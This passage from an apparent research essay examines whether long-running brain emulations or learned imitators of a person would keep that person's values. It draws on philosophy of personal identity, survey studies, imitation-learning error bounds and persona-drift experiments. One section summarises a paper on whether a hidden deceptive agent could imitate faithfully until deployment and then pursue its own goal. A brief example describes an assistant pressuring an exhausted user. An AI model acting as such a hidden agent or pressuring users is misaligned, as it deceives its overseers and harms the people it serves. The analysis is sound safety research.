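It also matters which links fade. Big Questions Online quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who imagines living as long as Methuselah. He forgets growing up in Chicago, gives up philosophy for something like organic chemistry, begins to lose his compassion at about 300 and is completely self-absorbed by 500. The change of field would presumably bother him less than the loss of compassion. Kagan thinks the old man would still be him, but that this would give him little of what he wants from survival.

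### Which self should be obeyed?

In Parfit's best-known example about changing ideals, a young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. As *Parfit and the Russians* recounts, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to. If he loses his ideals, she is to regard the man who asks "only as his corrupted later self", as quoted in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016). In middle age he does ask, and says he releases her from the promise. She thinks that the man she promised no longer exists, so nobody can release her.

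Her view is awkward because if the older man is someone else, he cannot cancel a promise made to the young one, but it is hard to see what right the young man had to give away another man's land. If they are the same person, the young man could dispose of his own inheritance, but the older man can release his wife from the promise. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, argued that as connections weaken, people have less reason to treat a later self as bound by an earlier self's commitments. His argument does not require the two selves to be literally different people.

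Suppose that the doctor from the first section does what the Russian did. Before her scan, she tells her trustees to spend her estate on strangers abroad and to ignore any later request to stop. After three subjective centuries, her emulation cares most about the honour of the family line and asks the trustees to spend the money on restoring the family graves. At 1,000 times human speed, less than four months have passed outside. The doctor may well still be alive, in which case the trustees can ask her, an option the Russian's wife did not have.

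If the doctor has died, the trustees still have good reason to refuse. The estate was hers, and an emulation that no longer shares her priorities has a weak claim to speak for her. It has a much better claim to decide about its own life and the money it earned during those three centuries. Her instructions about those would, like the young Russian's gift of land, try to control what belongs to someone else.

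She could also have delegated the decision. People give power of attorney to a sister or a lawyer without thinking of her as the same person as themselves. Christiano's indirect normativity is a similar delegation, since whatever the virtual human finally concludes is accepted. The later self's authority can therefore come from the original's instructions rather than from being the same person, but those instructions need to distinguish "do what I want now" from "do whatever I come to think". Someone who gave the second instruction without expecting to lose her compassion might reasonably feel that she had not agreed to the result.

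### Boredom or becoming someone else

Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would go wrong whether or not the person changed. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. She took an elixir of life at 42 and has stayed that age for three hundred years. Everything now leaves her bored and indifferent, and in the end she refuses to take the elixir again.

Williams thought that people go on living because they have desires that give them a reason to, such as the wish to finish a book or bring up a child. He called these desires categorical because they do not depend on the person already expecting to be alive. A person with a fixed character has a limited number of them and will eventually run out. If her character keeps changing, she can acquire new ones, but then she has to ask whether the future person is still her, and whether that person's life is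 connected closely enough to her present aims to give her a reason to want it.

In "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994), the philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that some pleasures exhaust themselves, such as the satisfaction of climbing a particular mountain to prove that one can, but others are repeatable, such as good food, music, sex and prayer. Against Professional Philosophy (2020) notes that his argument requires people to space these pleasures out suitably. Someone who ate the same splendid meal every night would tire of it, but that doesn't mean she would tire of eating it twice a year. Fischer also rejected Williams's demand that boredom be unthinkable in an endless life. As Burley (2009) explains the objection, nobody asks that of an ordinary life before calling it worthwhile.

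Elina's story does not isolate the effect of long life, either. She has lived in secret and outlived everyone she loved, which could make a person cold even if she still had plenty of categorical desires. An emulation running alone might have the same trouble, but a community of emulations that all lived for centuries would not. Engineers might be able to edit out boredom, but doing so would change the character they were trying to keep.

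1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) reports a reply to the other half of the dilemma: desires already change this much in ordinary lives. Toddlers have good reason to live into adulthood, even though they will then want things they cannot yet imagine wanting. This is a good reply about whether a long life is worth living. It is less helpful to someone who agreed to a scan so that her priorities would influence the future, because an adult is a poor representative of the wishes he had as a toddler.

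Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion, in which a few people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. Designers choosing whom to copy would be making the same bet for someone else, with at most a century of her life as evidence. For a run of five hundred years, she would not need to enjoy living forever, but Elina had already tired of life at 342.

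### What people think makes someone the same person

Philosophers disagree about identity, but ordinary people's judgements follow a fairly clear pattern. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, asked 148 Americans about Jim, an accountant who receives a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Participants rated how strongly they disagreed that he was still Jim, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.3 if he thought and acted as before, 3.7 if he had lost either his memories or all his desires, and 4.8 if he had lost his moral conscience.

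In two of their other experiments, participants rated how much particular changes would alter a person, from 0% to 100%. In one, a pill removed a single trait. In the other, participants imagined meeting a friend they had last seen forty years earlier, when both were young. Of all the experiments, this one is the most like meeting an emulation after a long run.

| What changes | After taking a pill | In a friend after forty years |
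|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 61% | 62% |
| Personality | 52% | 45% |
| Memories | 39% | 36% |
| Desires and preferences | 40% | 31% |
| Perception | 38% | 30% |

These averages depend on which traits the researchers listed under each heading, and some of the moral ones, such as cruelty, were extreme. But in the experiment about the old friend, all 14 moral traits, including mild ones such as humility, scored higher than every other trait. The type of memory mattered too. In the pill experiment, losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53%, while losing memories of commuting scored 22%.

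People could answer differently about someone they know, so Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 relatives and friends of people with degenerative brain diseases. They rated how much the patient was still the same person underneath, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.2 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement, 3.4 for Alzheimer's disease, and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour. The three diseases impaired daily life about equally. In a statistical model of all the patients, moral change was by far the best predictor of how much a patient seemed like someone else, and memory loss made no measurable difference.

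The same people reported both the moral change and the loss of identity, so a wife who felt her husband had become a stranger might also have judged his morals more harshly. In the model for Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimated effect of memory loss was moderate but not statistically significant, and 114 patients may have been too few to detect a real effect. The study also measured only how patients seemed to others. Still, the results are consistent with the earlier experiments and come from people most of whom saw the patient every day.

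Moral improvement counts as a change too. In the experiment about the old friend, becoming more generous scored 61%, compared with 71% for becoming cruel. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that moral change in either direction disrupts people's sense of identity more than memory loss does. But Strohminger and colleagues (2017) describe a widespread tendency to think of a person's "true self" as good. Friends might therefore welcome a kinder emulation as the woman's true self, even though she had never been like that before the scan.

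Although this doesn't tell us what identity is, it suggests that most people would find an emulation that had kept all its memories but lost its compassion less like the original person than one that had lost its memories.

People's beliefs about their own identity can also affect how they behave. In *On Intertemporal Selfishness* (2011), Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky had graduating students read that graduation would either change who they were or leave it much the same. Those who expected to change were more inclined to take a smaller reward soon than to wait for a larger one. Bartels and other colleagues later found that people who expected to change more also gave more to charity. An emulation that expected to become someone else might therefore be generous but careless about its own future, including precautions against drift. However, these experiments involved modest sums and ordinary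 lifetimes, and the Tibetan monastics who denied having a lasting self were unusually unwilling to give up time for a stranger.

### What the original's character can tell us

Designers would presumably choose someone to copy on the strength of her record. That record is evidence about the imitation only as far as the relevant traits persist. If a trait follows a bell curve across the population, and *r* is the correlation between the original's score and the imitation's after some period, then

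best estimate for the imitation = *r* × the original's distance from the average.

Suppose the doctor is more honest than about 98% of people, or two standard deviations above average. After ten years, the regression model gives a correlation of .82, so the best estimate for her emulation is 1.64 standard deviations above average, with only about a 0.2% chance that it is less honest than the average person. After a century, the fixed-core model's correlation of .51 gives an estimate of 1.02 and a 12% chance. The regression model's .13 gives 0.26 and a 40% chance, so her record would by then be of little use in predicting the emulation's honesty.

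These figures are the same whether or not the emulation is still the person who was copied. If a court ruled that it is, the ruling could settle who owns the doctor's house, but it would not make the emulation more honest. If Lewis is right that a different person now occupies the simulation, overseers could still trust her if she had kept the doctor's honesty. Identity matters to the prediction only indirectly, for instance if an emulation that believes it is the doctor feels bound by her promises.

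Before acting on the emulation's moral conclusions, overseers would need recent evidence of its character. They could ask the people who knew the doctor best, since the dementia study suggests that families pay close attention to moral change. But most of the relatives in that study saw the patient daily. If the emulation ran 1,000 times faster than the doctor's husband and he talked to it every evening, 2.7 years would pass for it between conversations, and he would have spoken to it only 36 times in its first century.

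## Can a model trained on human records imitate an age no human has reached?

A brain emulation would simulate the processes that change a person over time. If the simulation were accurate enough, its values would drift much as the person's would have in the same surroundings. A model trained to imitate people has only examples of human behavior, none from anyone older than 122. If developers ran such a model for 300 subjective years and its values changed, the person it imitates might have changed in the same way, or the model might have predicted that person badly.

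Suppose we rate how much someone cares about strangers from 0 to 10. If the imitation starts out accurate, then at any later time

change in the imitation = change in the real person + the model's error.

Suppose the imitation of a woman falls from 7 to 4 over three centuries. The woman herself might have fallen to 4, which makes the error 0, stayed at 7, which makes it −3, or risen to 9, which makes it −5. An observer sees only the imitation's fall. For the first few decades, they could compare it with how people usually change as they age, but after that they have no basis for comparison.

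Running the model a hundred times would not show whether it can imitate an age no human has reached. If the runs ended far apart, the model might be unreliable, but copies of a real person would also end far apart. If the runs agreed, they might share an error from the same training text. Accuracy at human ages is also weak evidence, because a learned imitator could fit the human data well while following any of the three models of slow drift described earlier, which diverge only over longer periods.

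### How small errors build up

The simplest way to train an imitator is behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation. The first stage of training a language model is a special case, with human writers as the experts and the next word or word fragment as the action. When the model runs by itself, its own outputs become part of the next situation. One mistake can put it in a situation the expert never faced, where it has no examples to follow and is likely to make more mistakes. For example, a driving model trained only on recordings of cars in the middle of the lane has no examples of how to recover when it drifts towards the verge.

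Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the classic limit on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let *ε* be the chance of a mistake at each step in the situations the expert meets, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Over *T* steps,

extra cost ≤ *T*²*ε*.

The model has *T* chances to go wrong, each with probability *ε*, and a single mistake can spoil up to *T* steps, so it makes at most *T*²*ε* mistakes on average. If *T* is 10,000 and *ε* is one in a million, that limit is 100. Some tasks come close to it. In an example by Kääriäinen, each output depends on the one before, so after one slip every output is wrong until another slip reverses it. That task produces about 50 mistakes with the same numbers.

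For a language model, 10,000 steps is roughly 7,500 words. The limit becomes useless at a million steps, because it then allows every step to be a mistake. An imitation that produced 10,000 words a day would reach a million steps in about eleven weeks.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger, is to let the model act, ask the expert what she would have done in the situations it reached, add her answers to the training data and train again. If *ε* now measures mistakes in the model's own situations, then

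extra cost ≤ *uT**ε*,

where *u* is the most that one mistake can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When *u* is 1, the limit for the same run falls from 100 to 0.01. The method beat earlier ones at steering a car in a racing game, with a human player as the expert.

Ross and colleagues point out that *u* is small if the expert can soon get back to where she would have been without the mistake. A small error in a person's values would fade if all reflection led to one endpoint, but with two endpoints, as in the earlier arithmetic, it could decide which one she reaches. If the real woman took over after such an error, she would continue from the altered values instead of returning to her own. So if reflection is path dependent, *u* could be nearly as large as *T*, and the corrected limit would be no better than the original.

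The other difficulty is that nobody can supply the corrections. A racing driver can say how to steer when the car is on the verge, but no living person knows what she would think at age 300. Her guess would be another extrapolation from human lifetimes.

#### Do long runs have to be harder?

Later work has weakened the worry about quadratic growth. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is also used to train language models and penalizes a model according to how little probability it gave to what the expert did. They showed that the model's shortfall relative to the expert need grow only in proportion to *T*, without any corrections, if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the model uses one set of parameters throughout, and some setting of those parameters matches the expert exactly. If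 the total score for a run also stays within a fixed range, however long the run, the shortfall need not grow at all. This fitted their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where the imitators fell no further behind the expert on longer runs.

People do not always act the same way in the same situation, and when an expert's actions are partly random, quadratic growth is still possible in the worst case. Foster and colleagues also measure training data in complete demonstrations, each as long as the run to be imitated. Their result therefore means that long runs need not be much harder to copy if there are enough records of runs that long, but there are no records of a 300-year human life.

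It also matters whether some setting of the parameters matches the expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines the case where none does. It measures the mismatch between the model's whole sequences and the expert's, and shows that over *T* steps, ordinary training can choose a model whose mismatch is about *T* times that of the best one available. If the best model's mismatch were one in a million, the trained model's could be around one in a hundred over 10,000 steps. No method that adds up a separate loss for each step can avoid this in general, and the kind of method that can takes an impractical amount of computing.

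Rohatgi and colleagues mention that the assumption can fail when the expert's actions depend on her full history but the model uses only part of it. A woman of 300 would act on three centuries of experience, most of which would have changed her brain but left no written trace.

### Copying a person or copying how she learns

An imitator might also change too little. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that a language model can copy what a person is like today but not how years of learning would change him. He thinks a model can imitate "Joe today" and Joe after a month of studying an introductory branch of mathematics, because people at both stages have written plenty of text. He thinks it cannot imitate Joe spending years building a field that is missing from its training data.

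To explain why, Byrnes imagines a model that watches another program learn an Atari game from scratch over a million rounds of practice. The program improves because each round adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Developers then freeze the model's own weights and ask it to continue as the program would. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power would work out the program's learning method and run it. A real model has to reproduce the effects of millions of weight changes with its own weights fixed, and Byrnes considers this impossible in practice.

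Byrnes applies the argument to people in the kind of run that Christiano's proposal needs. He imagines a datacentre full of geniuses, sealed for the equivalent of a hundred years, and expects that anyone who opened it would find new sciences and new schools of philosophy. If the geniuses were language models with frozen weights, he expects much less, however long their context windows. As a test, he suggests training a model on data with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Nobody had tried this when he wrote.

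One reader replied that a model can write notes to itself so that later steps build on earlier insights, and that training by reward might teach it to write notes it can absorb quickly. Byrnes answered that the notes are just more text. He said a model that does not understand matrices would have to work out what the notes mean again at every step, with only a limited number of operations. Another reader said that ten years ago the same argument would have seemed to rule out the eight-hour programming tasks that models can now do. Byrnes doubts that those tasks require learning, since somebody who had read billions of lines of code could do them by recombining what they already knew. That explanation is possible, but it makes his claim hard to test with any task that resembles existing work.

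If Byrnes is right, a frozen imitator asked to live for 300 years might keep its values only because it could not learn anything that would change them, which would look like admirable stability. An imitator could also both fail to learn and make compounding errors. These two faults might partly cancel out, so that its values changed by a plausible-looking amount but not for the reasons a human's would.

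Developers could update the weights during the run, and several of Byrnes's readers pointed to new methods for doing so. But the updates would come from a learning procedure the developers had chosen. Unless that procedure changed values the way a human brain does, it would be another source of drift that had nothing to do with the person imitated.

### Is a learned imitator safe anyway?

An imitator that misjudges what a person would value at age 300 might still be harmless. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they had it. A model that gained such control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and a good imitation learner should not make such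 a glaring error.

Most of their paper answers six arguments to the contrary. In one of these, training produces a hidden agent inside the model. The agent imitates people faithfully until the developers release the model, then pursues a goal of its own. Cohen and Hutter reply that such an agent would not improve the model's predictions during training. Its only useful role would be to approve the output of the part that imitates humans, which takes no intelligence. Training would therefore tend to gradually remove the agent or put its parameters to better use. They admit that this reply depends on the model's design and is not conclusive.

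Another of the six arguments is that a model might learn to imitate people in most situations but act in a ruthlessly optimal way in a few. The paper's reply is that such a model would be a needlessly complicated explanation of the training data, since humans produced all of it. This gives some reason to expect human-like behaviour in new situations too, because the simplest rule that fits human data probably produces something human-like elsewhere. It gives much less reason to expect an accurate imitation of a particular person at age 300, because "her values drift towards the average" and "part of her never changes" are both simple rules that lead to very different people.

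So the argument supports the claim that an imitation would stay within the human range far better than the claim that it would stay the same person, and it does so only if the imitation remains good in circumstances outside the data. Cohen and Hutter largely assume that it would. They can say that a model that exterminates humanity is easy to distinguish from a person, but nobody could say which subtler behaviour would distinguish a bad imitation of a 300-year-old from a good one. They also limit their conclusion to imitation. They consider agents that learn by reward to plan over the long term much more dangerous, and developers now train most language models partly by reward.

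### Simulated people over days and weeks

Researchers already use language models to play particular kinds of people, and some have checked whether the characters keep their values. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, created 1,238 characters from real answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. Each character had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. Pairs of characters discussed topics such as retirement ages and unemployment benefits. After each conversation, the model summarized the conversation and how it might affect the character's values, and it received these summaries in later conversations.

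Another language model judged which values each character expressed. Under the stricter of two standards, fewer than half of the characters expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations, but few changed afterwards.

| Model | Expressed the assigned values at the start | Drifted later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

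Low drift is of little use if a character starts with the wrong values. The assigned profiles gave 10.3% of characters traditional, survival-oriented values, but by the end 18.4% had them with GPT-4o and 39.2% with Gemma. Characters with moderate values became rarer with all three models. Details such as age, religion and occupation, which were supposed to make the characters lifelike, apparently made them less faithful to their assigned values. When the researchers removed these details and gave 82 characters only their values, GPT-4o's success at the start rose to 71%.

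The drift figures may also be too low. Atif and colleagues compared each character's first two conversations with its complete history, which included those two. The average character had about six conversations of ten turns each, so the first two made up about a third of the complete history.

If the risk of drift stayed the same in every later conversation, half of GPT-4o's characters would have drifted after about 150 more conversations, and half of Gemma's after about 44. But some of the apparent drift may be inconsistent judging, which would not accumulate.

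In *E2Sim*, Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran a longer simulation of ten characters over 60 days, with six periods of activity a day. When the researchers simply asked a language model to write each day's events, between 60.5% and 73.5% of the characters' actions were near-copies of others, depending on how much history the model received and in what form. Telling the model to be realistic and varied did not prevent this.

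The researchers' own system, E2Sim, reduced the figure to 22.3%. It tracks each character's goals, plans and knowledge, introduces outside events, and picks at random among several possible outcomes of an action, because the model otherwise tended to make every action succeed. When the researchers stopped the characters from forming new long-term goals after day 60, the characters had no active project in 30% of periods by the second week, compared with 1% in the full system. Yet their consistency score rose, since a character who never starts anything new is easy to keep consistent.

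E2Sim cannot show whether values drift, because it fixes each character's personality, habits and highest aspirations in advance. Gong and colleagues ran each version only once, and the same language model generated the lives and judged them. They also say their scores measure whether a life is coherent, not whether it resembles a real person's. Still, the results suggest a practical problem for simulations that last centuries. If a simulated person stagnates unless the software supplies surprises and setbacks, any later change in her values will depend partly on which ones the designers chose.

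Errors can also build up without a character meeting anyone new. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes how a language model's guesses about a user stay in the conversation and become evidence for its next guesses, until they count for more than what the user has just written. This is the feedback behind the *T*² limit, occurring in a conversation. Yao illustrates it with an invented example, in which an assistant keeps pressing an exhausted worker to finish a report, but doesn't measure how often it happens.

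All these runs are extremely short. Sixty days is about 1/1,800 of 300 years. But short runs can measure a model's errors fairly cleanly. At a yearly stability of .98, a real person's correlation with her former self would still be above .99 after 60 days, so nearly all the drift an imitation shows in that time is error.

The main obstacle to longer runs is that researchers would have no way to grade the resulting biographies. Cost is a smaller obstacle. Seven simulated days of E2Sim took about 71 minutes and cost an estimated $6.83. At that rate, simulating ten characters for 300 years would take just over two years of computing and cost about $107,000, if the cost did not rise as their histories grew.

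### Asking for a 300-year-old

Someone could tell a model that it is 300 years old and ask what it values, instead of simulating every year. This avoids three centuries of accumulated errors, but the answer would depend on which training texts the request resembles, and any first-person account of being 300 years old is fiction. The model might produce a weary immortal like Elina Makropulos, because writers have often imagined long life that way.

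Cohen and Hutter argue that a model continuing a story about an all-powerful AI will write what a human author would write, and that the author does not know how to take over the real world. In the same way, an author who invents a 300-year-old woman does not know what three centuries would do to her. A model imitating her might give a moving and consistent answer, but that answer would be evidence of how novelists imagine someone that old.

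A model might also assume that a 300-year-old is like an 80-year-old, with a failing body and little time left. Or it might ignore the age and answer as usual. Atif and colleagues' characters often failed to express values that real survey respondents held, so a model is unlikely to do better with an age no one has reached.

Researchers could look for these habits by asking a model to answer the same values questionnaire as a person aged 40, 60, 80, 100, 150 and 300. If the answers stopped changing at about 90, the model would probably be imitating an ordinary old person. A sudden jump beyond 120 would suggest that it was drawing on fiction. A smooth trend would be harder to interpret, since the model might just be extrapolating from younger ages.

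A better test would check the answers against real lives. Developers could train a model only on what people wrote before they turned 60, then have it predict what particular people valued at 80. This resembles Byrnes's test with linear algebra, and a model trained on the texts of one period could similarly be checked against later history. If the model failed, there would be no reason to trust its predictions about a 300-year-old. Success would show that it could extrapolate twenty years beyond its data, but imitating a 300-year-old would mean going at least 178 years beyond the oldest person on record.

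## Should an imitation keep the values of its era or change with society?

Societies change their values too, so anyone who builds an imitation to serve for centuries has to decide how its values should relate to those of the society around it. One option, anchoring, freezes the imitation's values at the date of copying. Another, following, lets them change with the values of the living society. A third, re-synchronising, updates them at intervals from the living original. These options would lead to very different imitations, though nobody yet knows how to carry out any of them reliably.

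Samuel Sewall, a Boston merchant and judge, sat on the court that sent nineteen people to the gallows in the Salem witch trials of 1692. Five years later he stood in church while the minister read his confession of guilt aloud. In 1700 he published *The Selling of Joseph*, one of the first attacks on slavery printed in America, though it also claimed that Africans could never properly join white society. Suppose someone had made an imitation of him that year, and Massachusetts consulted it today about slavery and about a marriage between two men.

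An anchored Sewall would condemn slavery and be horrified by the marriage, since sex between men was a capital crime in his Massachusetts. The date of the copy would also matter, because one anchored in 1692 might still be willing to hang people based on other people's visions.

An imitation that followed society would probably accept the marriage, as most people in Massachusetts now do. But few of Sewall's neighbours shared his objection to slavery in 1700, so the imitation would soon have dropped it. It might not have objected again until the 1780s, when the state's courts turned against slavery.

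A re-synchronised imitation would have changed as Sewall did until he died in 1730. After that, its designers would have had to anchor it, let it follow society or re-synchronise it with someone else. If they had anchored it, it would probably give much the same answers today as the copy from 1700.

### How a society changes its mind

A society's values can change even if no individual's do. Suppose half of all adults belong to an older generation and half to a younger one. If 20% of the older generation and 40% of the younger support some reform, overall support is 30%. Twenty years later, half of the older generation has died, and new adults, 60% of whom support the reform, have taken their place. Support is now 40%, although nobody has changed their mind. Sociologists call this generational replacement. If support had instead risen to 60%, replacement would explain 10 points of the increase,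 and the other 20 would have come from people who changed their views.

Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023. The sociologist Dawn Baunach used the General Social Survey to study the change between 1988 and 2006. She attributed about a third of it to younger generations replacing older ones and about two-thirds to individuals changing their views.

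In a 2013 Pew survey, 14% of all adults said they had changed their minds in favour of same-sex marriage. About a third of them said it was because they knew someone gay, and just under a fifth said that the world had changed or that such marriages had become common. The first group had learned something about the people affected, while the second seems more to have followed a fashion. Both explanations assume that people know why they changed their minds, and they may not.

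Kiley and Vaisey found that most adults' attitudes are fairly settled, so the shift in attitudes toward same-sex marriage is unusual. In 2022 they and Ted Underwood, a literary scholar, found a similar pattern in fiction. Across 10,830 works published between 1880 and 1999, the author's year of birth was a better explanation than the year of publication for slightly more than half of the change over time.

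An imitation that followed its society for 300 years would therefore adopt the values of each new generation, which real people seldom do even over one lifetime. It would keep its name and memories while its values changed, as a newspaper or a church can, so although it may be useful, it would hardly be an imitation of Sewall.

Anchored imitations could slow social change if many of them were voters, because they would not die. If everyone in the older generation had lived on and kept their views, support for the reform would have reached only 36% after twenty years instead of 40%.

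### What anchoring protects, and what it preserves

An imitation is easier to hold to account if it keeps the values of its era. The people who authorize it can examine those values before it runs, and if it later acts against those values, something has gone wrong. If an imitation is supposed to change with society, its overseers may struggle to tell a fault from a legitimate update.

An anchored imitation is also harder to manipulate. A following imitation has to find out what society values, so anyone who can rig the surveys or flood public debate with fake opinions can change its values. Even with accurate information, it could adopt a society's values at a bad time, such as during a witch panic.

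The obvious objection to anchoring an imitation to the values of its era is that this preserves the era's moral errors along with its insights. People in 2300 might be as appalled by something we all accept as we are by slavery. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, make a similar argument about present-day AI. Developers usually train AI systems on the preferences of people alive now, including any moral mistakes those people share. If the systems then influence what people believe, they may help entrench those mistakes.

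An imitation with anchored values could also make bad decisions because it did not know enough. Sewall knew nothing about germs or evolution, and had probably never met two men living openly as a couple. The designers could let his imitation learn such facts while keeping its values fixed, but his beliefs and values are as hard to separate as anyone's. If the imitation stopped believing that God forbade sex between men, it might stop objecting to such relationships, or it might still be disgusted by them.

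How much these errors matter depends on the imitation's job. An imitation of Sewall that kept the values of his era would make a terrible ruler of modern Massachusetts, but it could be a valuable adviser because it would notice changes that everyone else took for granted.

### Is society a good guide?

Changing with society makes most sense for an imitation if societies tend to improve. Robin Hanson, the economist who expects old minds to become fragile, has argued since about 2023 that modern societies may be drifting instead. He argues that the world used to contain many small peasant cultures, and those with harmful customs tended to shrink or disappear. Today, in his account, there are fewer distinct cultures, they copy one another, and their norms change faster. Peace and wealth also let them survive bad customs for longer, so changes can accumulate whether or not they help a culture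 last. His main example is the birth rate, which is now too low to maintain the population in more than half of the world's countries.

Hanson's argument is about which cultures survive, and a culture can survive by being cruel. Conquest and slavery helped some societies spread for centuries. So even if he is right about the mechanism, his argument gives an imitation little reason to prefer the values of 1700. The figures on same-sex marriage are also some evidence against pure drift, because many people changed their minds after getting to know someone the issue affected.

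Some people expect unguided social change to resemble a random walk, like the one described earlier for a single mind. If it does, a society's chance of returning to its old values depends on how many ways those values can vary. In 1921 the mathematician George Pólya proved that a random walk along a line or on a flat grid will eventually return to its starting point. In three dimensions the chance of ever returning is about 34%, and in eight it is about 7%. If a society's values can change independently in dozens of ways, it will probably never return to the values of 1700. Human biology may prevent some of this drift, since people everywhere need food, company and sleep, but it hasn't stopped societies from disagreeing about slavery.

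If values followed a random walk, the best forecast of next century's values would be this century's, but if they followed a trend, projecting it forward should give a better forecast. *ProgressGym* offers a rough way to compare these forecasts. Qiu and colleagues further trained versions of Llama 3, a modern language model, on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st, to stand in for the people of those centuries. They then measured the models' values on 19 scales, using 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews.

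They then trained other models on the preferences of one century after another and scored how close these models came to the values of later centuries. Some models followed the latest preferences, while others projected past changes forward. Which approach scored higher depended on the training method. With one method, the best follower scored 31.7 and the best projecting model 31.3. With another, the best projecting model scored 29.5 and the best follower 23.3.

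This does not settle whether there is a trend. The researchers call the results exploratory, and nine centuries provide very few data points. The stand-ins are a bigger problem, because Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any medieval text, and the researchers found that its historical versions had only a limited ability to reflect how values had changed.

### When society follows the imitation

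If an imitation of Sewall advised millions of people, some of them would come to agree with it. If it also followed public opinion, it would then find its own views in that opinion and become more confident in them. A second experiment in *ProgressGym* included this kind of influence by training each century's stand-in on the AI's answers. When both approaches used the same training method, the best projection kept the stand-ins slightly closer to the course of history than following did, scoring 39.0 against 36.7.

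Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worked out when such a loop would get out of control. In their mathematical model, an AI adviser and its users are trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each of them keeps taking new, slightly inaccurate measurements. The AI gives each user's stated belief a weight of *a*, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of *b*, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The users treat the AI as an independent source, although it has learned partly from them, so they count their own opinions twice. With *n* users, each round trip from the AI to the users and back multiplies the confidence in circulation by

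*n* × *a* × *b*.

If each round trip multiplies confidence by less than 1, the echo fades and the group eventually finds the truth. If the factor is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while evidence from new measurements accumulates much more slowly. The group then becomes certain of an answer that depends heavily on its early errors, and has no chance of ever settling on the truth. With 100 users, a weight of 0.1 on each side is enough to reach the threshold. If both weights were 0.2, each round trip would multiply confidence by four, and five round trips would multiply it by about a thousand.

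As Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, people may give each voice less weight in a larger crowd. Some people also check facts for themselves. But the model's assumption that everyone keeps measuring the truth is too optimistic for values. If there is no moral truth, or no good way to measure it, nothing in the feedback loop would correct an early mistake, even if the feedback were weak.

Anchoring also has an advantage in this model. An anchored imitation would give its users' opinions no weight, so *a* would be 0 and there would be no echo. It could still persuade everyone of Sewall's errors, but it would not treat their agreement as new evidence that he was right.

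The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 characters, all played by a small language model. Another copy of the model played an authority that read their opinions and reported a summary back to them. The characters discussed four topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four, their opinions became much more alike and ended near one extreme. On one topic, the average began near the middle of the scale and finished at about 0.9 out of 1. However, the same model played everyone, so the model's tendencies could have pushed all the characters in the same direction, and the characters encountered no new evidence.

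To look for the effect in real life, Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of ideas in people's messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, this variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. They could examine three dates when the site switched to a newer version of either model, and the trend turned downwards each time. The newer versions had presumably learned from more recent human data. Among the most active users, new versions were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

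That is suggestive at best, because people may ask a chatbot about fewer subjects once they have learned what it is good for, without any change in their values. The mathematical model gives a good reason to worry about an influential imitation that follows society, but there is little evidence yet that such a loop has changed anyone's values.

### Can old texts supply the values of an era?

Designers might try to make a learned imitator keep the values of its era by training it only on texts from that era. Researchers have recently built several models this way, mostly to study history. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained one on English texts from 1700 to 1913, after removing as much later material as they could. The model had still learned about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced this to library records that sometimes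 gave the year a series began instead of the year a volume appeared.

A wrong date is fairly easy to spot, but Luo and colleagues warn that later social values could get into a model in the same way and would be much harder to detect. An imitation might seem to show that people in 1913 held surprisingly modern views only because its training data included a later book with the wrong date.

Models trained on a period's texts pick up some of its prejudices. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish texts from before 1918. When the researchers gave one of them the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", it wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spread drunkenness, a stock figure of the time. A neutral opening produced a birth notice. Each is a single example, and the first prompt raised a subject that invited prejudice, so they show what a model can produce but not how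 common such views were.

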